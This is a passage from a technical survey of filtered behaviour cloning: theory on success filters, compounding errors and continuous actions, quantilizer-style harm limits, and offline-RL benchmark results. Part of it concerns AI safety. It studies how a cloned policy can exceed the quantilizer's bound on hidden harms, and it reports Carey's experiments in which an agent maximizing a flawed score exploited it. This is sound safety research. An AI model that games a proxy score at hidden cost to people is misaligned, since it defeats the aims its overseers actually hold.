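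Brandfonbrener and colleagues give examples that come within a constant factor of this bound, so its looseness doesn't just reflect a crude proof. In one example, the first action always earns 1 − ε, while the second earns 1 with probability ε and otherwise nothing. When ε is 0.01, both actions give their usual result at least 99% of the time. Yet a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always chooses the second action, and so earns 0.01 on average instead of 0.99.

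Strict cut-offs can also fail when luck plays no part, because very few episodes pass them. In one of their deterministic examples, with H steps per episode, a filter favours the better first action only if its threshold is a return that fewer than one in 10^(H/2) episodes achieve, or one in ten billion for a 20-step task. They also simulated a point that moved at random around a plane, earning 1 for each step in a central goal and losing 1 for each step in a ring around it. Walks that reached the goal usually spent more time in the ring than in the goal, so they tended to earn less than walks that stayed away from both, which earned zero. Return-conditioned policies trained on 100 such walks did not learn to earn a positive return.

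### The cut-off as a substitute for the real aim

Russo replies that these failures come from a mismatch between the success test and the true objective. He first shows how to filter on graded returns without this mismatch. The engineer rescales the returns to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps each episode with probability equal to its rescaled return. The expected fraction of episodes kept then equals the average rescaled return, so improving one improves the other, and the guarantee for success tests applies.

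In the example with payoffs of 10 and 100, this filter keeps every demonstration that earned 100 and one in ten of those that earned 10. The clone takes the sure action 10 times out of 11 and averages 9.2, compared with the demonstrators' 5.5. A plain cut-off at 10 gives a higher average, 9.9, and a cut-off at 100 gives a far lower one.

Russo's formula accounts for both results. It compares the gain from filtering with a cut-off to the gain from the random filter, where each gain is the improvement in expected return from taking one action from the clone and then continuing as the humans would:

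gain with cut-off / gain with random filter = √(I_cut / I_random) × correlation

The two I terms are the action-influence under each test, so the square root measures how much more sharply the cut-off separates the actions. The correlation, which Russo calls alignment, is between each action's chance of passing the cut-off and its average return. Moving from the random filter to a cut-off at 10 raises the action-influence from 0.67 to 0.96 and leaves the correlation at 1, so the gain is 20% larger. A cut-off at 100 separates the actions most sharply, with an action-influence of 1, but it ranks them in the wrong order, so the correlation is −1.

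Russo's own illustration has 100 levers, which the demonstrators pull equally often. Ninety-nine of them pay 0.5 on average, but their payoffs bunch up near 0 and near 1. The remaining lever averages 0.9 and nearly always pays close to that. The following table is an original calculation from the distributions he specifies:

| Cut-off | Best lever passes | Other levers pass, on average | Best lever's share of kept pulls | Clone's average return |
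|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 2.0% | 0.508 |
| 0.85 | 80% | 26% | 3.1% | 0.512 |
| 0.98 | 5% | 10% | 0.6% | 0.502 |
| 0.99 | 1.5% | 7% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

Raising the cut-off helps as long as the steady lever passes it more often than the erratic levers do. Above about 0.97, the erratic levers pass more often, so the filter selects for volatility. A cut-off of 0.98 keeps roughly the top 10% of pulls, which is a common choice in practice, but here it does slightly worse than no filter. Even with the best cut-off in the table, the clone pulls the best lever only about 3% of the time. The random filter averages 0.507, so it is safe but does worse than a well-chosen cut-off.

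### Better than the demonstrators, or as good as possible

Russo agrees with the 2022 papers that a high cut-off can select for luck, and that luck in the transitions makes the kept episodes differ from the clone's own. They differ over what filtering should achieve. Paster and colleagues ask whether the clone reliably gets the outcome it was trained on, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues also compare it with the best possible policy. Russo asks whether the clone improves on the demonstrators.

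In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, cloning only the successes improves on the demonstrators but falls far short of the best available policy. One action succeeds 90% of the time, but the demonstrators take it only 10% of the time. The other succeeds 10% of the time, and they take it the remaining 90% of the time. The two actions produce equal numbers of successes, so π+ takes each half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 18% for the demonstrators and 90% for always taking the better action. Yang and colleagues ran this test with 1,000 recorded choices and several values for the probabilities. Cloning the successes always produced a policy that took the two actions equally often, while Dichotomy of Control found the better one.

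The success test in this example is exactly the true objective, so misalignment cannot explain the shortfall. Russo's other explanation, that success conditioning fails by barely changing the policy, doesn't fit either, since the probability of the better action rises from 10% to 50%. His measure of policy change correctly captures this large improvement, but not how much better the policy could have been. Similarly, the reward in the 2048 experiment was already pass or fail, yet the return-conditioned policy won far fewer games than ESPER.

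Russo's account is therefore the better guide to whether filtering will do harm, while the earlier papers better show how far it may fall short. If the goal is pass-or-fail, an engineer can filter on it directly and expect no loss, apart from errors in fitting the clone. With graded scores, the random filter gives the same assurance, but the gain is modest. A cut-off may gain more, but choosing a good one requires knowing how each action's payoffs vary, and a single episode's return does not separate skill from luck. The engineer therefore has to estimate each action's average result or run the cloned policies and compare them, the kind of work filtering was meant to avoid.

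## Theory with finite data: how filtering changes compounding errors

The number of demonstrations is always limited, so the clone makes errors that π+ would not. Researchers first worked out how much such errors hurt performance in ordinary cloning, without a filter. Filtering changes their results because it leaves only qN of the N demonstrations to learn from and makes the states in those demonstrations differ from those that even a perfect copy would visit.

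### The quadratic bound

The best-known result about ordinary cloning comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it with its conditions. An episode has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the states that the demonstrator visits, the clone picks a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε, averaged over the steps. The expected total costs, J, then satisfy

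J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake. Until its first mistake, the clone takes the demonstrator's actions and so stays in the demonstrator's states, where it makes Tε mistakes per episode on average. The probability of making any mistake is therefore at most Tε. The other factor comes from the number of steps a mistake can affect. After the first mistake, the clone may be in states it has never seen, so the theorem assumes the worst case, in which every remaining step has a cost 1 higher than it would have had. If T is 100 and ε is one in 10,000, the clone makes a mistake in at most 1% of episodes, and its expected extra cost is at most 1. Doubling T with the same ε raises that limit to 4.

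Some tasks do behave this way. Ross and colleagues cite a formula that Kääriäinen derived in 2006 for the number of mistakes made when predicting a sequence one item at a time. It applies, for example, to a model that has to write the same digit, 0 or 1, over and over by copying the previous digit, and that copies wrongly with probability 0.001. In training, the previous digit is always correct, so the model makes 0.1 mistakes per 100 digits on average. In use, the model copies its own last digit, so one slip makes every later digit wrong until another slip reverses it. The formula gives an average of 4.7 wrong digits in a sequence of 100 and 17.7 in a sequence of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of mistakes.

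A mistake does less harm if the demonstrator could recover from it within a few steps, but the clone benefits only if it has learned to recover too. Ross and colleagues' bound for such tasks grows linearly with T. It requires ε to be small in the states the clone itself reaches, which interactive correction is meant to achieve.

### When longer episodes do no extra harm

The quadratic bound compares long and short episodes at the same error rate per step. But a long demonstration has more steps to learn from, so a clone trained on long demonstrations may make fewer errors per step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) recounts that Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that training with the logarithmic loss can remove the horizon penalty altogether in some settings. Their analysis compares the probabilities that the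 clone and the demonstrator give to whole episodes.

A simplified argument shows why whole episodes are the right unit. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, and the engineer has a list of K candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's own. The engineer picks any candidate that agrees with every recorded action. A candidate that would depart from the demonstrator somewhere in a fraction p of episodes has a probability of at most (1 − p)^N of agreeing with all N demonstrations. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy departs from the demonstrator in at most

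log(K/δ) / N

of all episodes. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, that is 1.8% of episodes, whether they last ten steps or 10,000. In the other 98.2%, the clone does exactly what the demonstrator would have done. If the task simply succeeds or fails, the clone's success rate is therefore at most 1.8 percentage points below the demonstrator's.

The bound grows with the horizon T if either the reward at stake in an episode or the difficulty of learning the policy grows with T. If a clone can lose up to 1 unit of reward at each step, it can lose up to T over an episode, and the bound grows linearly. If the clone has separate parameters for every time step, there are far more candidate policies to choose from in a long episode, so log K also grows with T.

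The simplified argument doesn't cover π+, because π+ usually takes different actions on different visits to the same state. At the courier's fork, π+ takes the pass 57.7% of the time, so even a perfect copy, choosing independently, would take a different road from π+ on 49% of trips. Counting disagreements would score this copy badly. The logarithmic loss avoids the problem by comparing probabilities instead of individual choices.

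### Steering angles and other continuous actions

These guarantees assume that the clone can match the demonstrator's actions exactly, or at least their probabilities. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this is impossible when a deterministic demonstrator chooses from a continuous range, such as all steering angles. A clone that steers 12.301 degrees where the human steered 12.3 has made a tiny error, but it has not taken the same action. They prove that a learner can estimate a simple function from n perfect samples to within an average error of 1/n and still, in expectation, get the exact value wrong every time. The ε in the quadratic bound is then 1, so the bound is uninformative.

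Simchowitz and colleagues test whether small errors have small consequences in systems where the effect of any disturbance dies away. The effect t steps later is at most C × ρ^t times the size of the disturbance, where C is a constant and ρ is less than 1. They require this both when nobody is steering and when the demonstrator is. If it also holds when the clone steers, the effects of each error shrink over time, so the clone's total error in use is at most a fixed multiple of its total error on the demonstrations, however long the episode.

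The engineer doesn't know how the system responds to actions the demonstrator never took. Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of systems, each with its own demonstrator, that a learner cannot distinguish using the available demonstrations. Each demonstrator's way of steering is stable in its own system and unstable in the other. Not steering at all would be stable in both, but it would not imitate either demonstrator. Any smooth compromise the learner picks destabilizes one of the two systems, and small errors grow in that system.

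Their theorem concerns *simple* policies, which respond smoothly to the current state alone and whose random variation, if any, is the same in every state. There are tasks where a learner can get its error on the demonstrations down to some small ε, but where any method that returns a simple policy has an error in use of at least a constant times

min( 1.05^H × ε, 1/(M_s L²) )

where H is the number of steps, and L and M_s describe how sharply the clone's actions may change from one state to another. The first term doubles about every 14 steps and reaches 131 times ε after 100. The second is a ceiling on the growth. More data helps, though perhaps not much. In these tasks ε falls as n^(−s/k), where n is the number of demonstrations, s measures how smooth the demonstrator's policy is and k is a dimension of the problem. If s is 2 and k is 4, offsetting the factor of 131 takes about 17,000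 times as many demonstrations.

Filtering by outcome would not help, because the demonstrators in these constructions always have zero cost, so the filter would keep every episode. The theorem also covers methods that use rewards in more elaborate ways, as long as they learn only from the recorded data and return a simple policy.

The bound does not always hold for more complicated policies. In a simulation of the system from the proof, plain cloning with squared error drifted badly. A *diffusion policy*, which produces each action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, drifted less. Action chunking, which means predicting four or eight actions at a time and carrying them all out before looking at the state again, reduced the drift further. But sending no commands eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system settles down by itself. If the system can be unstable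 without commands, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that every method that learns only from recorded demonstrations fails on some tasks.

Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain cloning works when the demonstrator keeps the system stable and the demonstrations spread out enough to cover the states around the usual path. An outcome filter may remove some of this spread, because it discards the most data from states where humans usually fail. They do not analyse such filters, so how much this matters for continuous control is an open question.

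### What the filter adds

In ordinary cloning, a perfect copy of the human policy visits each state as often as the demonstrations contain it. Filtered cloning loses this match, and Russo gives a bound that includes the effect. It says that the success rates of the clone and π+ differ by at most

√(MΔ / 2)

M is the mismatch factor, and Δ is the clone's *excess loss*, which is its logarithmic loss on kept demonstrations minus the loss π+ would have on them. Russo sums the loss over a whole episode, whereas training software usually reports an average per step. In a 100-step task, an excess of 0.0001 per step makes Δ equal to 0.01.

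The proof uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It has four steps:

1. In any given state, the actions in the kept demonstrations follow π+. The clone's excess loss there is therefore the KL divergence between the action probabilities of π+ and those of the clone. Adding these up over the states in the kept demonstrations gives Δ.
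2. When π+ acts, it visits no state more than M times as often as the kept demonstrations contain it. KL divergence is never negative, so adding up the same divergences over the states π+ visits gives at most MΔ.
3. The clone and π+ face the same starts and the same transition probabilities, so only their choices of action can make their episodes differ. The sum from the previous step is therefore the KL divergence between their whole episodes.
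4. Pinsker's inequality states that if two distributions have a KL divergence of D, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most √(D/2). Success is one such event.

T does not appear in the result, although longer episodes may increase both Δ and M. If M is 1, an excess loss of 0.01 limits the difference in success rates to 7 percentage points. With the courier's M of 8.2, the limit is 20 points. In that example π+ beats the humans by 12.1 points, so the limit doesn't guarantee that the clone beats them. The excess loss would have to be below 0.0036 to guarantee that.

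Filtering also raises the excess loss Δ because it leaves fewer demonstrations to train on. If Δ is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, as it roughly is for many models once they have plenty of data, then keeping a fraction q of them multiplies Δ by 1/q, and filtering multiplies the whole bound by √(M/q). For the courier, M/q is 11.5, so the engineer would need 11.5 times as many recorded trips to place the filtered clone as close to π+ as an ordinary clone is to the human policy. A filter that keeps the top 10% needs ten times as many demonstrations even where M is 1. Developers of language models can often generate the extra samples cheaply, but a robotics team has to pay people to record them.

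Filtering can still help despite this extra error, because π+ is a better policy to copy. It helps when π+ improves on π0 by more than the clone loses by copying π+ less accurately.

### Where the bound is loose

M depends on the single worst state, even if π+ almost never goes there. If the human couriers arrive on time from some state only once in 10,000 attempts, and π+ reaches that state as often as they do, the ratio there is 0.71/0.0001, or 7,100. At an excess loss of 0.01, the bound is then about 6, which is useless because success rates can't differ by more than 1. But if only one trip in a million reaches that state, the clone's behaviour there hardly affects its success rate.

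A small change to Russo's proof, original here, deals with such states. Set some states aside and let M′ be the largest ratio among the rest. Until π+ reaches one of the states set aside, the proof works as before with M′ in place of M. After that, assume the clone does as badly as possible. The difference in success rates is then at most

√(M′Δ / 2) + P(π+ reaches a state set aside)

In the courier example, M′ is 1 once the stuck state is set aside. At an excess loss of 0.01, the new bound is 0.07 + 0.115, or about 0.19, which is slightly tighter than the old bound of 0.20. The improvement is much larger for the state that one trip in a million reaches.

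The two terms correspond to two ways a clone can reach unfamiliar states, through its own mistakes, as in ordinary cloning, or through bad luck that the filter removed from its data. Bad luck can lead the clone to these states even if it has made no mistakes so far.

Russo assumes discrete states and actions. If a demonstrator always chooses one exact steering angle and the clone spreads its probability smoothly over nearby angles, the KL divergence is infinite and the bound is useless. Simchowitz and colleagues' analysis is therefore a better guide to how errors grow in robots with continuous controls, although it doesn't include filtering.

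### The courier with 100 demonstrations

The courier figures here are original calculations from the example's invented probabilities. The probability that a human driver takes the pass, gets stuck and then cuts through the fence is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. An engineer who records 100 trips should expect to keep about 71, of which only about one shows the driver cutting through the fence. The probability that no trip shows this is 0.99^100, or 37%.

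| Trips recorded | Trips kept, on average | Fence-cutting trips, on average | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 100 | 71 | 1 | 37% |
| 300 | 213 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 710 | 10 | 0.004% |

If none of the kept trips includes a stuck van, on average four in seven of them took the pass, so a typical clone takes the pass 57.1% of the time. Its behavior when stuck depends on how the network happens to generalize from driving on open roads. If it always fails when stuck, it arrives on time with probability 0.571 × 0.8 + 0.429 × 0.6, or 71.4%. The humans arrived on time 71% of the time, and exact π+ would do so 83.1% of the time. The clone therefore loses nearly all of the gain from filtering, although it has learned the choice of road almost perfectly.

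When stuck, this clone does worse than the people it copied, who got out one time in ten. An ordinary clone trained on all 100 trips would have had about ten examples of stuck vans. It would mostly have learned to wait for help, but it might also have learned about the fence.

A learner that treats "stuck on the pass" as a single state and copies what it saw there can learn to cut the fence from one trip. Averaged over possible sets of 100 trips, its chance of arriving on time is about 79%. But real vans get stuck in many positions, in different weather and beside different fences, so a neural network may not learn a general response from one example.

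### Why held-out loss misses the problem

Engineers usually check a clone by measuring its loss on demonstrations held out from training. If they hold out only demonstrations that the filter kept, and none of the kept trips contains a stuck van, then none of the held-out trips does either. The clone's loss can then be as low as a perfect copy's, whatever the clone would do on the mountain.

Suppose instead that the kept trips contain stuck vans in the expected proportion, one in 71. If the engineer holds out 14 trips, there is still an 82% chance that none of them includes a stuck van. A single held-out trip with a stuck van could be very informative, because a clone that gives the fence a probability of one in 1,000 would have a loss of 6.9 on it.

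A much larger held-out set includes the cases a smaller one misses, but still gives them too little weight. The table below assumes that the clone chooses between the roads exactly as π+ does and differs from it only in how often it cuts through the fence when stuck. The excess loss is the long-run average over kept trips.

| Clone cuts the fence, if stuck | Excess loss per kept trip | On time in use |
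|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 83.1% |
| 50% | 0.010 | 77.3% |
| 10% | 0.032 | 72.7% |
| 1% | 0.065 | 71.7% |

In the second row, almost half of the clone's improvement over the humans is gone, but its average loss has risen only from 0.681 to 0.691. Even a perfect copy has a loss of 0.681, because nobody can predict with certainty which road a human will take. On a real task, the engineer would not know this minimum. With 71 held-out trips, chance differences in the drivers' choices would typically move the average by about 0.02, twice the change the engineer is trying to detect.

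The loss is so insensitive because stuck vans make up 1.4% of the kept trips but 11.5% of the trips the policy will drive. Collecting more kept trips reduces the noise but doesn't change these percentages. The discarded trips contain nine out of ten of the stuck vans, so the engineer could learn from them how often vans get stuck. But the driver waited for help and arrived late in every one of them, so they contain no example of the action π+ would take.

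## Whether the limit on harm survives cloning

The safety argument for filtered cloning concerns harms that the success test does not measure, such as the fence the courier cut. It comes from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who presented the *quantilizer* at a workshop in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

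Taylor proposed this as an alternative to a machine that searches for the single highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, describes such a machine trying to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it crashes the market. If people rarely do things that cause a crash, a machine that samples from the top tenth of their behaviour will rarely do them either, and its expected harm is at most ten times theirs.

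### The proof for whole demonstrations

Let P0(τ) be the probability that a human produces the episode τ, and P+(τ) the share of τ among the kept episodes. Filtering deletes some episodes and scales up the rest by 1/q. So for any cost c that is never negative:

P+(τ) ≤ P0(τ) / q

Σ P+(τ) × c(τ) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P0(τ) × c(τ)

The second line multiplies the first by the cost and sums over all episodes. The argument's main attraction is that the engineer doesn't need to know the cost function, or even to have thought of the harm. In the courier example q is 0.71, so the limit is 1.41 times the human rate. Humans cut the fence on 1% of all trips and 1.4% of the kept trips. This is exactly at the limit, because every trip with a cut fence arrives on time and passes the filter.

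The limit requires that harm never be negative, because otherwise hidden benefits could offset hidden harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides the true value of an action into a score available to the machine and a hidden remainder. If the remainder is never positive and averages −k for the humans, it lowers the true value a quantilizer achieves by at most k/q on average. If the remainder can be positive without limit, this guarantee no longer holds. Suppose half of all human trips do 100 units of unseen good and the other half do 100 units of unseen harm. The humans do no net harm on average, but a filter that happens to keep only the second half leaves an average harm of 100. The limit still holds for the harm counted alone, which averaged 50 before the filter and could at most double because the filter keeps half the trips. But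 that is little reassurance when ordinary behaviour has large effects in both directions.

### From the kept trips to new ones

The proof applies to the kept trips as they happened, including the weather. Replaying entire kept trips chosen at random would stay within the limit, but a cloned policy can repeat only the driver's actions, so the proof does not cover it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses the example of a lottery, where learning that someone won should not change our beliefs about the odds of the draw. A policy cloned from lottery winners would buy tickets but win no more often than other ticket buyers.

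The following derivation of what happens to the limit is original here, though it uses only the formula for π+. The humans and π+ face the same starts and transition probabilities, so these cancel when we divide the probability of an episode under π+ by its probability under the humans. Only the actions remain:

P(τ under π+) / P0(τ) = product over steps t of Q(s_t, a_t) / V(s_t)

For a successful episode, we can pair each Q with the V of the next state instead:

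P(τ under π+) / P0(τ) = 1/V(s_1) × product over steps t of Q(s_t, a_t) / V(s_{t+1})

Here V is 1 at the end of a successful episode. Each factor in the second product is the chance of success just before the environment responds to an action, divided by the chance just after. If the response is deterministic, the two chances are equal and the factor is 1. If every episode also starts in the same state, V(s_1) is q and the expression equals 1/q. Failed episodes then have probability zero under π+, so the exact policy is subject to the same limit as the kept demonstrations. Levine finds the same agreement for his softer kind of filter, where the policy's episodes match the conditioned ones exactly if transitions are deterministic.

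With random transitions, an unlucky step lowers the chance of success and leaves a factor above 1. A lucky step leaves a factor below 1. The courier's trips fall into five kinds:

| Trip | Humans | Kept trips | π+ | π+ relative to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, straight through, on time | 40% | 56.3% | 46.2% | 1.15 |
| Pass, stuck, cuts the fence, on time | 1% | 1.4% | 11.5% | 11.5 |
| Pass, stuck, waits, late | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
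| Valley, on time | 30% | 42.3% | 25.4% | 0.85 |
| Valley, late | 20% | 0% | 16.9% | 0.85 |

For the trip with the cut fence, getting stuck gives a factor of 0.82/0.1, or 8.2. Multiplying this by 1/q, or 1.41, gives 11.5. The policy therefore exceeds the limit by a factor of 8.2, even though it copies the kept actions perfectly.

Asking people what they would do when stuck would lower the rate of fence-cutting, since most would wait. Filtering does not make every harm more common. If drivers who swear at other traffic arrive on time just as often as drivers who don't, π+ swears exactly as often as humans do in the same state. The harms most likely to become more common are those that help an episode succeed despite bad luck.

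### Hard starts

Even without luck, the limit can fail if episodes start in different states, because the ratio for a successful episode is then 1/V(s_1) instead of 1/q. The van that begins half its trips wedged between two walls is an example. Successful escapes make up 5% of all human trips but 50% of the trips π+ makes. If the way out is across a flower bed, π+ drives over the flowers ten times as often as the humans did, although the kept fraction of 0.5 gives an expected limit of two.

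The same problem can arise with language models. The online essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a quantilizer built by training a model on human text, drawing many answers to a task and returning the best. Drawing that many samples takes a lot of compute, so a comment on the essay suggests training a student model on filtered data instead, provided that the safety problem has otherwise been solved. Each prompt is then a starting state. If only one in 1,000 answers to some prompt passes the filter, a student that clones the filtered data exactly will always give answers of that kind, which makes them 1,000 times as likely on that prompt, whatever fraction of the data is kept overall.

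An engineer can restore the limit by ranking the answers to each prompt separately and keeping the top tenth of each set. The chance of passing is then 10% from every start, and the ratio is at most ten. However, the top tenth of the answers to a hard prompt may all be wrong. This remedy also depends on deterministic transitions, so it doesn't cover a model whose episodes include unpredictable replies from people or websites.

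### A weaker limit for harms that add up

The mismatch factor M gives a limit that does survive random transitions, also derived here. The exact π+ visits each state at most M times as often as the kept demonstrations contain it, and in each state it takes each action as often as they do. The kept demonstrations contain any state-action pair at most 1/q times as often as the full set. So if the cost of an episode is the sum of non-negative costs for its individual steps,

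expected cost under π+ ≤ (M/q) × expected cost under the humans

For the courier's fence, M/q is 11.5, which equals the increase in the table. For the wedged van, it is 5/0.5 = 10, which also equals the actual increase. But an engineer can't determine M from the kept demonstrations, because M depends on which states π+ visits when it acts.

Harms that depend on a combination of actions can grow much faster. Suppose a courier's only route crosses three passes in a row, each with the same chances of getting stuck and of cutting a fence as before. Waiting for help on any pass makes the delivery late. Humans arrive on time on 55% of trips, so 1/q is 1.8 and M/q is 14.9. Suppose also that a herd of cattle reaches the railway only if all three fences are down. A human trip causes this with probability 0.02³, or one in 125,000. Under π+ the probability is 0.2³, or one in 125, which is 1,000 times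 higher.

Combinations also cause problems for quantilizers that make a series of separate choices. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Choosing from the top tenth three separate times can make a particular sequence of three choices up to 1,000 times as common, whereas choosing from the top tenth of whole sequences can make it at most ten times as common. When transitions are random, a policy cloned from filtered whole demonstrations can behave like the first procedure, even though the filtering itself looks like the second, which is safer.

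### What π+ still cannot do

π+ only reweights the actions humans took in each state, so it never forces another car off the road if no courier did, however much time this would save. Unlike Taylor's stock-market machine, which could find a strategy no trader had tried, π+ is limited to actions in the record. It can still combine those actions in new sequences, as in the example of the three fences, and these may do harm that no recorded episode did.

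There is also a limit on each choice. A chance of success can't exceed 1, so the formula for π+ implies

π+(a | s) ≤ π0(a | s) / V(s)

This is the quantilizer's limit with q replaced by the success rate from the current state, so it is weakest in states where humans usually fail. It allows an increase by a factor of 1.41 at the courier's fork and by a factor of ten in the stuck state.

Russo adds a limit on how much the probability of a rare action can increase. If the χ² divergence between the old and new action probabilities in a state stays below a fixed limit, a small probability δ can rise only to about √δ times a constant. With a χ² limit of 1, for example, the probability of an action that humans take once in 10,000 visits can rise to about 1%. Many other training methods limit the KL divergence instead, and a KL limit of 1 would let the same probability rise to about 16%.

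But the χ² limit that applies to π+ is not fixed in advance. In the stuck state it is 9, which allows the complete switch to fence-cutting. Russo's trust-region result limits only the total over the states in the kept trips, which is 0.15 per trip for the courier. When the same changes are weighted by the states that π+ visits, the total is 1.06, seven times as much. The average change can therefore be small even if the policy reverses completely in a state that the kept trips seldom contain.

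### Errors in the clone

All these limits apply to the exact π+. A neural network normally gives every possible action some probability, including actions that no human took in the current state. If it gives such actions a total probability of one in 10,000 at each step, its average loss rises by only about 0.0001 per step. Over 100 steps, it takes at least one such action in about 1% of episodes.

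The bound from finite-data theory applies to any event, including harm. The clone's probability of causing a given harm is within √(MΔ/2) of the exact policy's, where Δ is the excess loss. Because the bound limits the absolute difference between these probabilities and not their ratio, it is nearly useless for rare disasters. Suppose humans cause a disaster in one episode in a million and the engineer keeps the top 10%. The quantilizer's limit is then one in 100,000. Even if M is 1 and the exact policy meets this limit, the bound guarantees that the clone stays within twice that rate only if the excess loss is below 0.0000000002, which is too small to measure with any practical held-out set.

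Carey notes that the guarantee applies to the exact quantilizer, not to the learned approximation. Carey tested the approximation on three simulated tasks, each with a visible score that differed from the real aim. In one, a car had to reach a finish line, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to travel forwards, but the score rewarded leaning. In the third, a pinball game, a player could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey treated as unwanted. Carey ranked human episodes by the visible score, cloned the top fractions, and compared these clones with a clone of all the episodes and with a reinforcement-learning agent trained to maximize the visible score.

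The agent that directly maximized the flawed score exploited it in all three tasks, and the filtered clones did better on the real aim. Cloning the top 1% of the hopping episodes worked substantially better than ordinary cloning, but cloning larger fractions made little difference. On the other two tasks, filtered clones did somewhat worse than ordinary ones, and one of these, pinball, was the only task that met the theorem's condition on hidden rewards. These results support filtered cloning over direct maximization of a flawed score, but they don't test the factor of 1/q because the experiment compares only scores.

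### Filtering drivers instead of trips

Carey also notes that, in a task with many steps, the theorem's "action" has to mean a whole policy. This suggests a version of the limit that holds even when luck affects outcomes. An engineer can choose the best fraction q of the drivers, rather than the best trips, and clone all of their trips, including the late ones. These trips contain the ordinary amount of bad luck, as long as the engineer did not use them to choose the drivers. If the state includes the trip's history, an exact copy of this group does at most 1/q times the average harm of all the drivers.

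Suppose one courier in ten always cuts the fence when stuck and the others always wait, which gives the same overall figures as before. The fence-cutters arrive on time on 80% of their trips and the others on 70%. If the engineer keeps the best tenth of the drivers, the copy cuts the fence on 10% of its trips, which is ten times the human average and exactly what the limit allows. If the engineer filters by trip instead, the copy cuts the fence slightly more often, on 11.5% of its trips, although the limit calculated from the 71% of trips kept is 1.4%.

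## Simulated benchmarks: filtered cloning against other offline methods

Researchers have tested filtered cloning mostly in simulators, as part of work on *offline reinforcement learning*, where a program learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded episodes and their rewards and can't test it until training is over. Filtered cloning usually serves as a simple baseline for comparison with a more elaborate method.

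### The recordings

Most of the data come from two public collections. In the best-known part of one of them, D4RL, three simulated bodies called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker earn rewards by moving forwards. In *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) used three sets of recordings for each body. One partly trained agent produced the "medium" set. The "medium-replay" set contains everything an agent did while learning to reach that level, and the "medium-expert" set combines medium episodes with an expert's. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert, though a policy can score above 100.

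The other collection, Robomimic, has tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as lifting a cube. People recorded some of the demonstrations, and the rest came from a reinforcement-learning agent saved at several stages of training.

### How the score depends on the kept fraction

In 2021, Chen and colleagues used percentile cloning to find out whether Decision Transformer, their return-conditioned policy, did more than imitate the best part of its data. They tested both methods on the medium and medium-replay sets for the three bodies and for Reacher, a simulated arm. Cloning all the data scored 39.5 on average and cloning the top 10% scored 56.7, about the same as Decision Transformer's 56.1. Averaging their scores separately for the two kinds of data shows where the gain came from:

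| Share of steps kept | Medium | Medium-replay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60.7 | 18.6 |
| 40% | 61.4 | 37.5 |
| 25% | 59.5 | 45.9 |
| 10% | 59.7 | 53.7 |

Filtering made almost no difference to the score on the medium data, where one agent of constant skill had produced every episode for each body. It nearly tripled the score on the medium-replay data, presumably because it removed the episodes from early in the agent's training.

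Filtering can produce a good policy from random behaviour if some of that behaviour solves the task. In a game that Chen and colleagues call Key-to-Door, an agent must pick up a key in one room, pass through an empty room and reach a door in a third. A random walk succeeds 3.1% of the time, so a success filter keeps about 31 walks out of 1,000. A policy cloned from the successes in 1,000 walks succeeded 69.9% of the time, and one cloned from the successes in 10,000 walks succeeded 95.1% of the time. Cloning all the walks gave a success rate below 2% in both cases. But in *RvS* (2021), a study of policies conditioned on a return or a goal, filtering failed on random movements of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. Cloning the best tenth of episodes scored 2.6 and cloning all of them scored 2.9, probably because even the best random episodes contained no walking to copy.

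Chen and colleagues also found that filtering lowered the clone's scores on four Atari games. They used 500,000 steps, 1% of the full recording of an agent learning to play. On Pong, where 100 is a professional player's score, the clone scored 85.2 with all the data, 72.7 with the top 40%, 13.3 with the top 25% and 2.5 with the top 10%. On Breakout, its score fell from 138.9 with all the data to 28.5 with the top 10%. The top 10% also did worst on Qbert and tied for worst on Seaquest.

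They attribute these results to a shortage of data. But the top 10% of the Atari data still held about 50,000 steps, at least as many as the top 10% of any medium-replay set, since none of those sets had more than about 400,000 steps. The form of the states may explain the difference. A simulated body's state is 11 or 17 numbers, while an Atari state is a stack of four video frames, so a network probably needs many more examples to learn what matters in it.

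### Adding filtered cloning to a published comparison

Bhargava and colleagues compared Decision Transformer with plain cloning and with CQL, which estimates the return following each action. They concluded that Decision Transformer was the best choice when rewards are sparse or the data are poor. They also cloned the best episodes separately and found that cloning worked best on the top 20–40% of the data. But in their main comparison, they used cloning only on complete datasets.

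Omori and colleagues added filtered cloning to the same set-up in 2025, with five training runs per method. For D4RL, they made the rewards sparse by moving all of an episode's reward to its last step, as Bhargava and colleagues had, and kept the top 10% of episodes. For Robomimic, they used the machine-generated data and kept only the successes. That left 244 of 1,500 episodes of lifting a cube and 716 of 3,900 episodes of the Can task, which involves moving objects from a bin into containers.

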